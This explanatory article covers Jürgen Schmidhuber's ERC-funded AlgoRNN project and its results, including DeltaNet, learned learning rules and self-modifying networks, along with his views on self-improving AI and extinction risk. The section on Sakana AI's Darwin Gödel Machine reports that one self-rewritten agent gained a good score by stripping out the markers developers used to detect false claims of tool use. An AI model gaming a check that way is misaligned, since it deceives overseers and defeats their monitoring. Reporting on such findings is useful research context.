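# Jürgen Schmidhuber: the AlgoRNN research grant and public statements on AI risk and credit

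## What was the AlgoRNN grant, and who led it?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, is a German computer scientist who works on artificial neural networks, the technology behind most of today's AI. He and Sepp Hochreiter invented the LSTM, a type of network that dominated much of language processing in the 2010s. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funding body for basic research, financed Schmidhuber's AlgoRNN project from October 2017 to March 2024. AlgoRNN is short for "Recurrent Neural Networks and Related Machines That Learn Algorithms". The project aimed to develop networks that learn whole procedures from examples, including procedures for learning.

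### From Munich to Lugano

A neural network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*. It consists of simple units, each of which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. To train the network, a computer runs it on examples, measures the error in its output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A person writes the rule for those shifts, and in an ordinary network the rule stays the same as the weights change.

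As a student, Schmidhuber was already unhappy with fixed learning rules. In the abstract of his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*, he argues that no small set of algorithms can capture the essence of learning, and that a learner needs many strategies suited to different contexts. Langdon reproduces the abstract in a bibliography of genetic programming. Genetic programming breeds computer programs by varying them at random, keeping the ones that score best and repeating the process. Schmidhuber applied the method to itself, so that a second level of breeding improves the programs that do the varying, a third improves the second, and so on. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) recalls drawing a robot that bootstraps itself for the thesis cover.

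The general name for this is *meta-learning*, which means learning a learning algorithm instead of using one fixed by a human designer. A system that goes on to improve its own method of improving itself would show *recursive self-improvement*, a prospect the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about informally in 1965. Schmidhuber (2017) described the missing ingredient as a framework around self-modifying code that lets only "useful" modifications run or survive. He also presented the 1987 thesis as the first concrete design for such a system. Both statements appear in slides put online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

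His best-known work dealt with a more practical problem. A *recurrent neural network*, or RNN, processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. USI's *Supervised recurrent networks*, a project page from the Università della Svizzera italiana in Lugano, puts the difference from other networks down to adaptive feedback connections. In the simplest version the state at step $t$ is

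$$h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state, $W$ and $U$ hold the weights and $f$ is the fixed function. Whatever the network retains about the start of a sentence has to survive in $h$ until the end of it.

Training such a network on long sequences used to fail for a reason that Hochreiter analysed in a 1991 thesis under Schmidhuber's supervision. To learn that an error at step 100 stems from something at step 1, the training procedure has to send a correction back through every step in between, and each step multiplies the correction by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, about 0.003% of the correction is left after 100 steps. The *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, gets round this with memory cells. In the version that became standard a few years later, a cell's content follows

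$$c_t = f_t \, c_{t-1} + i_t \, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is new content and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. With $f_t$ at 1 and $i_t$ at 0 the cell simply keeps what it has, for as long as necessary, and the correction passes back along the cell without shrinking.

By then Schmidhuber had left Munich. According to the career record at KAUST, the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, he became scientific director of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA in March 1995 and was a full professor at USI, one of IDSIA's two parent institutions, from 2009 to 2021. He joined KAUST on 1 October 2021 to run its AI Initiative, according to KAUST's *Professor Jürgen Schmidhuber appointed as the Director*. More recently, KAUST's *Juergen Schmidhuber* lists him as professor and co-chair of its Center of Excellence for Generative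 AI.

### How the ERC chose the project

An ERC Advanced Grant funds an established researcher's own project, on any topic. The European Research Council's *ERC Work Programme 2016* (2015), which set the rules for the round in which Schmidhuber applied, makes scientific excellence the sole criterion for both the researcher and the project. Applicants needed a strong record over the previous ten years, such as ten papers as senior author in leading journals or conferences. A panel of scientists first read each applicant's CV, track record and five-page synopsis, and read the full scientific proposal, of up to 15 pages, only if the applicant passed that stage. The panel assessed how ambitious and feasible the work was, and how far it was "high risk/high gain", where risk means the chance that the research fails.

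The European Research Council funded 231 of some 2,400 proposals, a success rate of 9.6%, according to its announcement of the results, *ERC Advanced Grants* (2017). So the award is decent evidence that computer scientists outside Schmidhuber's lab rated him and his plan highly in 2016 and 2017, though it doesn't show whether the plan worked.

AlgoRNN has the project number 742870 and belongs to the call ERC-2016-ADG. Sources differ on when Schmidhuber won the grant. USI's *A new ERC Grant for research in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a news item from that July, says he won it in June. But the European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2016 List of Principal Investigators* (2017), dated 3 April, already includes Schmidhuber and AlgoRNN. The ERC expected to sign the grant agreements around mid-July, so June may be the date of some step in the paperwork.

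The grant was worth €2.5 million, the normal ceiling for a five-year Advanced Grant. Fabio Disconzi's data sheet on AlgoRNN, a copy of the EU's open data, gives this figure and lists the EU as covering the entire cost and USI as the only participant. Under ERC rules, a flat 25% on top of direct costs goes to the host's overheads, which would leave roughly €2 million for the research itself. Much of that presumably went on staff, since Schmidhuber (2017) announced in *ERC Grant*, a July 2017 notice to a machine learning mailing list, that he meant to hire "numerous PhD students and postdocs" on this and other grants. The proposal also included a request for a "rather cheap" cluster of graphics processors, and USI said the team would have access to a supercomputer in Lugano with over 5,000 of them, then the third fastest in the world.

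The project ran from 1 October 2017 to 31 March 2024, according to USI's *AlgoRNN*. Disconzi's copy gives an end date 18 months earlier, 30 September 2022.

### Universal in theory

The project's published objective in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, is based on one claim about RNNs: "Although universal in theory, in practice they fail to learn important types of algorithms."

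An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that solves every case of a problem. "Universal" means that for any algorithm a computer can run, some RNN can run it too, if the network is large and precise enough and has enough time. Universality means that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them, which is the purpose of training.

The school method for adding two long numbers works digit by digit for numbers of any length, and only the carried digit has to be remembered between steps. A very small RNN could do this with the right weights. But if we train a network on sums of up to ten digits, many different weights can get those sums right without implementing the school method. The network may then get every training sum right but fail on sums of fifty digits, because it has fitted the examples without learning the algorithm.

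Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters, who are outside Schmidhuber's group, describe the same weakness in *Evolutionary training and abstraction yields algorithmic generalization of neural computers*. They write that neural networks are good at processing sensory data and finding hidden patterns but struggle to learn the kind of iterative, sequential or hierarchical strategies that carry over to unfamiliar problems, though adding an external memory has helped. The proposal's diagnosis was therefore fairly standard. Its objective was also vague about which "important types of algorithms" it meant, so a reader can't tell from it alone whether the project later closed the gap. The diagnosis applies to the networks of its time, since applications closed on 1 September 2016, nine months before Google researchers introduced the Transformer, which later displaced RNNs in most language processing.

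### The three research questions

The proposal first addresses memory. A plain RNN with 1,000 units has to store everything it retains about the recent past in 1,000 numbers. It can have up to a million weights connecting those units, but they stay fixed after training. *Fast weights* are connection strengths that change while the network processes its input, and so serve as short-term memory. Making even some of the million weights writable would greatly enlarge the memory without adding units, but something has to determine what to write and where. Schmidhuber proposed that an RNN should learn to do this through "internal spotlights of attention", learned signals that pick out one part of the memory to read or change. His test case was a network that answers detailed questions about a video it has just processed.

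Schmidhuber then asks in the proposal how such systems can "metalearn entire learning algorithms that outperform the original learning algorithms". Meta-learning usually has two loops. In the inner loop, a network learns a task by some rule, and in the outer loop, a second procedure adjusts that rule so that the inner loop learns faster or better across many tasks. People had long used outer loops to tune a setting or two, such as the size of each weight change, but Schmidhuber wanted the outer loop to produce the whole rule. He had argued decades earlier that this was possible. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, he described a recurrent network that can observe and alter its own weights, and concluded that networks can, in principle, improve their own weight-change algorithms.

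This is the part of the proposal closest to recursive self-improvement, but a human still writes the outer loop of the two-loop scheme, and a better inner rule doesn't by itself improve the outer loop that found it. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) make this point in *Self-Referential Meta Learning*, one of the papers from the grant, where they say that meta-learning removes the dependence on human engineering at one level and recreates it at the level above.

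Finally, Schmidhuber asked in the proposal how one network could "actively learn to exploit" the information in programs that another network has learned. The common way to transfer skill between networks is to copy the weights of a trained one and continue training on the new task. This works when the tasks are alike, but the second network inherits everything the first one learned. For example, suppose one network has learned to predict what a robot's camera will record after each movement, and a second network has to steer the robot to a door. Instead of working out from scratch how movement changes the view, the second network could learn to send queries to the first and use the replies. The hard part is learning which queries are worth sending.

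### Capability and safety

All of these aims concern capability: more memory, better learning algorithms, more reuse, and harder benchmarks to measure them on. The published objective mentions neither AI safety (research that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm) nor *existential risk from AI* (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future).

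This is weak evidence of Schmidhuber's opinions, because the objective is a one-paragraph summary of a much longer proposal and the ERC's criteria gave applicants no reason to discuss such things. The rules did require an ethics review table, an exclusive focus on civil applications, and respect for principles such as privacy and the protection of health. The panels' questions about the project itself covered its ambition, methods and resources, but not what might follow if a system that improves its own learning worked very well.

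### After the move to Saudi Arabia

Schmidhuber started at KAUST exactly four years after AlgoRNN began, with two and a half years of the grant still to run. ERC grants are portable, but only to a host in the EU or a country associated with its research programme, so the grant couldn't have followed him to Saudi Arabia. It stayed in Lugano. USI lists Schmidhuber as the person responsible for the project, and KAUST's career record has him as an adjunct professor at USI from 2021 and still as scientific director of IDSIA. (KAUST's own news item about the appointment, *Schmidhuber named Director of KAUST AI Initiative*, made the IDSIA post sound like a past one. But DLD's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a speaker page for a conference in June 2026, still gives him the title.)

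Work on the grant continued. In November 2021, Schmidhuber told applicants for jobs at KAUST that they might also collaborate with "my separate team in Switzerland" (*Hiring Faculty, PostDocs, and PhD Students in AI at KAUST*, 2021). The project's publication list on CORDIS continues into 2024. Bernard Ghanem, the deputy director of KAUST's AI Initiative, co-wrote at least one of the later papers, so the two teams overlapped somewhat.

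No public record at CORDIS, USI or KAUST shows who ran the Swiss team from day to day, or how Schmidhuber divided his time. This matters a little because the 2016 rules required the holder of an Advanced Grant to spend at least 30% of total working time on the project and at least 50% in the EU or an associated country, which would be hard to do while directing an institute in Saudi Arabia. He may have managed it, or the ERC may have agreed to other terms. Funders rarely publish such arrangements, so the lack of a record is not evidence of a breach. The team's last report, CORDIS's *Recurrent Neural Networks and Related Machines That Learn Algorithms*, covers only the science from April 2022 to March 2024, almost all of it done after the move.

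## What did the grant produce?

Schmidhuber's team wrote in its final report, which CORDIS publishes: "We have achieved the goals that we set ourselves". The results in five of the project's papers, which together cover all three research questions, were more mixed. The work on memory led to a component that Chinese companies now build into large language models. The attempts to learn new learning algorithms worked on small problems, and the study of reuse mainly showed that ordinary networks don't reuse what they have learned. All five papers acknowledge ERC grant 742870, and three also acknowledge funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation.

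### Memory: the delta rule

A Transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. The key works as a label, the value holds content that later tokens may need, and the query determines what to look up. The output at step $t$ is a weighted average of all the values so far:

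$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} \mathrm{softmax}_i(k_i^\top q_t)\, v_i.$$

The number $k_i^\top q_t$ measures how well key $i$ matches the query, and the softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The model must store every key and value, so its memory use grows with the length of the text, and each new token takes more computation than the last.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, begin by leaving out the softmax. What remains is a plain sum, and its terms can be regrouped:

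$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_t = W_t q_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top.$$

The bracket is a matrix of fixed size. The model can add each token to it and then discard the token. Such a model is a *linear Transformer*, which is also a recurrent network whose state is a matrix.

It is almost the same as a *fast weight programmer*, which Schmidhuber described in 1991. In that design, a slowly trained network outputs two vectors at each step, and their product changes the weights of a second network. Those weights are $W$. However, the 1991 version had no separate query, and linear Transformers usually include a normalising term. Parts of the derivation were also already known, and Schlag and colleagues cite work from 2016 and 2020 for them. The equivalence matters for Schmidhuber's claim to have invented a kind of Transformer in 1991,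 but Schlag and colleagues also use it to examine what this kind of memory can't do.

If all keys have length 1, looking up key $k_j$ returns $v_j$ plus some of every other value whose key overlaps with $k_j$. This interference disappears only if the keys are at right angles to each other, and a 64-dimensional space can hold only 64 such keys. When Schlag and colleagues had a model with 64-dimensional keys memorise random key-value pairs, errors began at about 60 pairs. Softmax attention worked well with far more pairs, but it also performed worse beyond 500.

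Addition also makes it hard to change anything. Suppose the memory is empty and the model stores the value 3 under a unit-length key $k$, then later stores 5 under the same key. Now $W = 3k^\top + 5k^\top = 8k^\top$, and looking up $k$ returns 8, which is neither value. The remedy in the paper is the *delta rule*, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960:

$$W \leftarrow W + \beta\,(v - Wk)\,k^\top.$$

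The model first retrieves the value already stored under the key $k$, which is $Wk$, and then adds the difference between that and the new value, scaled by $\beta$. If the stored value is 3 and the new value is 5, a $\beta$ of 1 adds 2, so the model then returns 5. With a $\beta$ of 0.5 for this second write, it would return 4. The network computes $\beta$ for every token, so it can learn during training when to overwrite a value and when to leave it unchanged. Values stored under keys at right angles to $k$ don't change. The memory still has room for only 64 clean entries, but the model can now control which ones it keeps.

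Schlag and colleagues called the result a Delta Network, which researchers have since shortened to DeltaNet. They tested it on Wikipedia articles and measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. With 40 million weights, an ordinary Transformer scored 34.1, a linear Transformer with plain addition 38.3 and DeltaNet 35.5. With 90 million, the scores were 29.6, 33.0 and 31.5. The delta rule closed two thirds of the gap between the linear and ordinary Transformers at the smaller size, but less than half at the larger one. In both cases the text was too long for the memory, which is where we would expect the rule to help most.

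The gap was much wider when the memory carried over from one stretch of text to the next. The additive version failed, with a perplexity above 260, while DeltaNet reached 29.4. Transformer-XL, a Transformer designed for long texts, reached 30.1 with about eight times as much memory as DeltaNet, and 25.5 with 48 times as much.

The paper's translation experiments test a separate way to increase capacity, using a function that spreads each key over more dimensions before the model stores anything. Their results don't bear on the delta rule. On English-to-German translation, the ordinary Transformer scored 27.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The simplest linear Transformer scored 26.8, and the new function scored 27.1 at its largest setting. A rival linear method, the Performer, matched the ordinary Transformer at that setting but did worse than the new function at a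 smaller one.

### Learning algorithms that a machine learned

*Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) describes MetaGenRL, a reinforcement learning system. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Normally a person writes the *objective function*, the formula that determines how the agent changes after each attempt. In MetaGenRL, a population of agents learns this formula.

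Twenty agents practise in two or more simulated environments. Each has a policy (a network that picks actions) and a critic (a network that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring). They all share one objective function $L_\alpha$, a small LSTM with about 15,000 weights $\alpha$. It processes the record of an attempt backwards, so that the later rewards come before the action that led to them, and outputs a number. Each agent then shifts its policy weights $\phi$ so as to lower that number:

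$$\phi' = \phi - \nabla_\phi L_\alpha.$$

The critic estimates how good the changed policy is, and the system adjusts $\alpha$ in the direction that would have improved $\phi'$. After 12 million steps across the population, Kirsch and colleagues froze $L_\alpha$ and used it to train new, randomly initialized agents in environments the population had never encountered.

The table gives the average reward in those unseen environments. Hopper, Cheetah, Walker and Ant are simulated robots that have to move forward, and Lunar is a spacecraft that has to land. PPO and DDPG/TD3 are learning algorithms that people designed. The populations trained in four environments had 40 agents.

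| Unseen environment | Population trained on | MetaGenRL | PPO | DDPG/TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Lunar, Cheetah | 2363 | 1894 | 2718 |
| Cheetah | Lunar, Hopper, Walker, Ant | 3106 | 1455 | 8315 |
| Lunar | Cheetah, Hopper | 18 | 187 | 288 |
| Lunar | Cheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant | −148 | 187 | 288 |

Two earlier meta-learning systems scored 5 and 8 on unseen Hopper, so a learned rule that worked there at all was progress. The rule didn't transfer to landing a spacecraft, and training it on more robots made its performance there worse. Another goal in the proposal was learning algorithms that outperform the original ones. MetaGenRL extends DDPG, and in these averages it never beats DDPG in an unseen environment, though Kirsch and colleagues report that their best configuration did so on Hopper. The new agents also still estimated future reward with a human-written rule, so MetaGenRL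 had learned only part of a learning algorithm.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber's *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2020) went further by removing backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error, from the inner loop. Their system replaces each weight with a tiny LSTM. All the LSTMs share about 2,400 trained parameters, but each has its own state, and these states (about 257,000 numbers in total) serve as the weights. So few shared parameters leave little room to memorise a particular task. After meta-training on handwritten digits, the system could learn to classify pictures of clothing. It learned quickly from few examples, but its final accuracy was somewhat lower than that of ordinary training. Kirsch and Schmidhuber call the work "only a proof of concept" because they had tried it only on small problems.

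The paper closest to recursive self-improvement is Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*. In DeltaNet a slow network writes the fast weights, but the slow network stays as training left it. A third network could rewrite the slow one, but then the third would be fixed, and so on without end. Irie and colleagues instead let a single matrix rewrite itself, which revives Schmidhuber's design from the 1990s. Leaving out some scaling functions, the rule is

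$$(y, k, q, \beta) = Wx, \qquad W \leftarrow W + \beta\,(Wq - Wk)\,k^\top.$$

This is the delta rule again, except that the matrix it updates also produces the key, the new value and the write strength. Ordinary training sets only the starting values of $W$.

On a standard test of recognising new kinds of object from one example each, the self-modifying matrix and DeltaNet both got 47.0% right. When the pictures switched midway from handwritten characters to photographs, the self-modifying matrix got 53.3% of the photographs right, against 50.4% for DeltaNet. On unseen levels of six video games it scored 20.0, compared with 18.6 for DeltaNet and 15.3 for a version with the self-modification switched off. The standard deviations of the game scores are just under 2, so self-modification probably helped, but the lead over DeltaNet could be chance.

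These tests show the matrix adapting to the task it is given, but none shows it getting better at improving itself. That adaptation is useful but much less than recursive self-improvement. Irie and colleagues left measuring self-improvement to later work. In one sentence, they also warned that nothing guarantees that the system's self-modifications will, in the long run, "preserve the original objective function it is trained for", and cited a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others on the risks of systems that learn to optimise. The possibility that a system may change its goals when it modifies itself is a standard problem in AI safety.

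### Do networks reuse what they learn?

The proposal's third question was how one network could exploit what another has learned. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) asked the more basic question of whether a network reuses even its own skills. They trained a network, froze its weights and picked one part of its task. Then they trained a *mask*, an on-off switch for every weight, with a penalty for each switch left on. The weights that stay on are the ones this part of the task needs.

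They first trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input. The networks had specialised to some extent, since the masks for the two operations overlapped in the layers nearest the input and output but much less in between. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

Csordás and colleagues then gave networks four numbers and asked for both $a+b$ and $c+d$. A network could do this by using one adder twice, but an LSTM they tested had learned addition separately for each pair. When they removed every weight it needed for $a+b$, its accuracy on $a+b$ fell from 100% to 2%, while its accuracy on $c+d$ stayed at 100%. The LSTM might have needed two adders because it was computing both sums at once, so they also tried presenting one pair at a time. The result was nearly the same (4% and 96%).

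They found something similar with SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. They first trained networks to handle the full range of commands. Then they learned a mask from examples in which "jump" appeared only on its own, while other verbs appeared in many combinations. With only the weights that the mask kept, the networks did much worse on combinations with "jump". If they had learned what "twice" means, they wouldn't have needed extra weights to apply it to another verb. The proposal had described this failure.

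Csordás and colleagues suggest that the problem is routing. To use one adder for two pairs of numbers, a network has to deliver both pairs to it in the same form, but in a standard network the weights that carry information also transform it. They call for research into designs that separate the two jobs but don't offer one in this paper.

### Were the goals achieved?

In its final report, the team claims only "substantial progress" on the three questions in the original proposal. It uses the word "achieved" for a different list of goals, which names MetaGenRL, so the team must have written that list well after the project began.

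Some of those goals are modest. For reuse, the team set out to "analyze" how networks could learn modular structure and "investigate" which built-in assumptions would help. The study of masks does much of that analysis. The goal for memory was to extend fast-weight networks to further kinds of learning, including meta-learning, and the self-modifying matrix is a fair example. The goal for learning algorithms was to extend MetaGenRL and "replace human-engineered algorithms". The papers above don't appear to achieve that replacement, since human-designed algorithms usually still perform better in them when given plenty of data. None of the five papers tries the proposal's own test case, answering questions about a video. Other papers on the project's long list may come closer.

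So "substantial progress" seems about right and "achieved" seems generous, at least for meta-learning. That isn't a bad outcome for a funder that asks for high-risk research.

### From DeltaNet to Qwen and Kimi

DeltaNet had little influence for its first three years because it was slow to train. Each write depends on what is already in the memory, so the 2021 program had to go through a text one token at a time, and graphics processors are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, removed this obstacle. They worked at MIT, Soochow University and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and began by rewriting the delta rule as

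$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each step now multiplies the memory by a matrix of a very simple kind, and mathematicians had found a compact way to multiply many such matrices together in the 1980s. With it, a processor can handle a chunk of 64 or 128 tokens in a few large operations. Yang and colleagues trained a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and it beat Mamba and GLA, two other models with a memory of fixed size.

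The delta rule still edits only one entry at a time, so the model can't quickly clear its memory when the subject changes. To address this, *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) multiplies the old memory by another number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which the network computes for each token. An $\alpha$ near 0 wipes the memory, and an $\alpha$ near 1 gives the plain delta rule. In one test, Gated DeltaNet found a number in about 4,000 tokens of text 92.2% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the plain version. But the ability to forget made it worse at retaining a single pass-key over 8,000 tokens of filler (91.8% against 98.8%).

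Many people therefore share credit for the layer that companies use today. The rule dates from 1960 and the fast-weight memory from 1991. The grant paid for part of the work that combined the two in a linear Transformer and showed that this helped, and researchers at MIT and NVIDIA then made it practical at scale. Others might have reached the same combination without the 2021 paper, but the later papers build on it directly and cite it.

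Alibaba soon adopted the method. Its Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, mixes Gated DeltaNet with full attention. The vLLM project, which makes software for running language models, supported it from release (vLLM, 2025). Qwen3-Next has 80 billion weights but did worse than an older Qwen model with 32 billion (Marie, *Qwen3.5*, 2026), which left open whether the method would scale. However, Qwen3-Next had trained on less than half as much text, so the comparison wasn't clean. Alibaba used the same design in Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights, and has kept it through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of Qwen4, 36 of the 48 layers are Gated DeltaNet. The others use a form of attention that can look up individual tokens, which a fixed-size memory can't do reliably.

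The Chinese company Moonshot AI took a similar approach in its Kimi models. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave each dimension of the key its own $\alpha$. Songlin Yang, the lead author of both 2024 papers, was a co-author. The team compared a 48-billion-weight hybrid, which combines layers of this type with some attention layers, with a model that had the same training but used full attention throughout. The hybrid did better on every task, needed up to 75% less memory for past tokens, and generated text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens.

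By September 2026, such layers were common enough that Stoica (2026), in *LeapQuant*, tested a method for compressing their memory on three model families, Qwen, Kimi and GLM. Hochreiter (2026), the LSTM's other inventor, proposes a possible successor to the delta rule in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*. He describes an update that disturbs the rest of the memory less, and reports that it often outperforms the DeltaNet family, especially on long texts.

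## Why does Schmidhuber welcome self-improving AI and reject warnings of extinction?

Since the 1970s, Schmidhuber has wanted to build an AI that learns to become smarter than he is, so that he can retire. He expects such machines to make human lives longer, healthier and easier. He also expects most of the machines to end up in space, with little reason to bother us. So he thinks warnings of extinction are misplaced. But he has also said there is no proof that we will be safe, and his statements from 2011 are some of the strongest evidence for his critics' case.

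### Improvement by proof

Schmidhuber's confidence comes partly from theory. In 2003, he published a design for the *Gödel machine*, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who studied what formal systems can prove about themselves.

The machine starts with a problem-solving program, a *utility function* that defines what counts as success, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its code and what it knows of its environment. While one part of the program works on the task, another part searches for proofs. It derives theorems from the axioms until it finds one of this form about a possible rewrite:

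$$E[U \mid \text{switch now}] > E[U \mid \text{don't switch yet}].$$

Here $U$ is the total reward from now on, and $E$ is its expected value given the axioms. Once the machine has the proof, it switches to the new program. The alternative to switching includes continuing to search, so the proof also shows that waiting for an even better rewrite has a lower expected reward, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. The process is recursive because the new program can contain a better proof searcher.

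The machine can use only what it can prove, though, and Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The machine might therefore never make a very helpful rewrite because it can't prove that the rewrite would help.

The theory also gives no practical speed. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Schmidhuber suggests starting the machine off with HSEARCH, a method by his former postdoc Marcus Hutter. HSEARCH goes through all possible proofs in order of length, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within a known time. It spends most of its time running the best one found so far. Its total running time on an input $x$ is at most about

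$$(1+\varepsilon)\,t(x) + c,$$

where $t(x)$ is the time the fastest provably correct program needs, $\varepsilon$ is as small as we like, and $c$ doesn't depend on $x$. For a large enough input, $c$ hardly matters. But $c$ includes the search through the proofs. If the proof we need is 1,000 bits long, which is about two lines of text, there are around $10^{301}$ candidates of that length. A computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would barely have started by the time the Sun burned out.

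Schmidhuber conceded in 2011 that this "ominous constant slowdown" matters for many real-world problems. He thought scaled-down versions might soon be practical, though the theorem itself gives no reason to expect that.

The proof requirement does have one safety advantage, because every rewrite is evaluated by the machine's current utility function. A Gödel machine therefore won't lose its goals by accident while improving itself, though it would preserve a terrible goal as well as a good one. The self-modifying network from the AlgoRNN grant had no such guarantee, as its designers pointed out.

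### Improvement by testing

Practical systems test their rewrites instead. Schmidhuber was doing this in the 1990s. His *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026) describes learning programs from 1994 onwards that could change how they changed themselves. The success-story algorithm favoured changes that kept raising the programs' reward per unit of time.

In 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and researchers at the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine. Despite its name, it relies on tests rather than proofs. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the code that lets the model read files, edit them and check its work. The system picks an agent, has it rewrite its own code in response to past failures, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Working versions go into the archive even if they score worse than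 their parents, because later rewrites may build on them.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. These are large gains, but the language model and the human-written procedure for choosing and testing agents did not change.

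Testing also removes the guarantee about goals, since a good score shows only that a rewrite did well on the test. In one experiment, the developers wanted the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version scored well by removing the markers the developers used to detect these claims.

In his September 2026 note, Schmidhuber writes that software-based self-improvement has become practical, but that "full" self-improvement will also need hardware that improves itself in the physical world. He explained the idea in *The Father of Generative AI Without Turing Award*, a 2024 interview with the Chinese technology outlet Jazzyear. A 3D printer can print some of its own parts, but people and other machines still have to mine the materials, make the remaining parts and repair it. Schmidhuber expects that societies of robots will eventually do all of this, allowing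 them to copy and improve themselves.

That may take a while. On the Big Technology Podcast in July 2026 (transcribed in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber*, 2026), he estimated that robots had improved by "maybe a factor of three" in 25 years, while computing power for the same price had grown enormously. He still hoped to see the breakthrough in his lifetime.

The lack of good robots is little reason for comfort. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in May 2023 that AIs that can't pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers" (Fortune, 2023).

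On 24 September 2026, Sakana AI announced that Schmidhuber was joining as Chief Scientific Advisor, alongside his existing posts. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) says he will help guide its new Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which aims to trigger "a compounding cycle of scientific discovery" that improves machine intelligence. The announcement contains no discussion of the risks of such a cycle. Schmidhuber was optimistic about self-improving AI long before he took the job, but he now has a professional stake in it.

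### What he said, and when

Schmidhuber was at his bleakest in a 2011 interview. Asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe us out, he answered "Low for the next few months", which is more of a joke than an estimate. He thought it highly probable that, within the next few decades, an AI at or below human level would turn itself into a vastly superhuman one in hours or days. He also quoted his own paper, which says that attempts to ensure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody publishes working code for a self-improving AI, many users will give it goals that conflict with those of other humans. He expected physics and the supply of resources to determine which AIs multiply, and the survivors to define good values in hindsight.

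By December 2017 he sounded much more reassuring. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said he would be very surprised if there were no AIs smarter than us within a few decades, but that such AIs would emigrate to space. He said no when asked whether we could die out as the Neanderthals did.

Public alarm grew in 2023, when prominent figures in technology published a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. In an interview that June with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Schmidhuber said that some of those who wrote such letters were just seeking attention. He said that AI "cannot be stopped" but can be channelled in a way that is good for humankind. He also said "there is no proof that we will be safe forever". He supported research on aligning AI with human values but doubted how far anyone could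 control the goals of very advanced systems, a doubt he had expressed more strongly in 2011.

In July 2024, Schmidhuber told Jazzyear that AI "currently" posed no new existential threats. Two years later, on the Big Technology Podcast, he didn't discuss extinction or a pause, but he confirmed an older prediction that people who choose to remain ordinary humans will no longer be major decision-makers. He expects "expanded minds", such as humans uploaded to computers and then enlarged, to compete with AIs that were never human, and expects these two groups to shape the universe.

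Existential risk from AI includes a permanent loss of human control over the future as well as extinction. Schmidhuber rejects the warnings of extinction, but he has predicted the loss of control for decades and doesn't seem to mind it. Unlike many sceptics, he accepts that AI will far surpass us and that we won't control it. His disagreement with Hinton is mostly about how AI will treat us once it makes the decisions.

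### Can anyone stop it?

Hinton partly agreed with Schmidhuber about a pause. Fortune reported that in May 2023 he called a pause "utterly unrealistic", while saying that AI was an existential risk and that we should put a lot of resources into dealing with it. An unstoppable technology can still be dangerous, and if we can't stop it, that is a reason to start safety work early.

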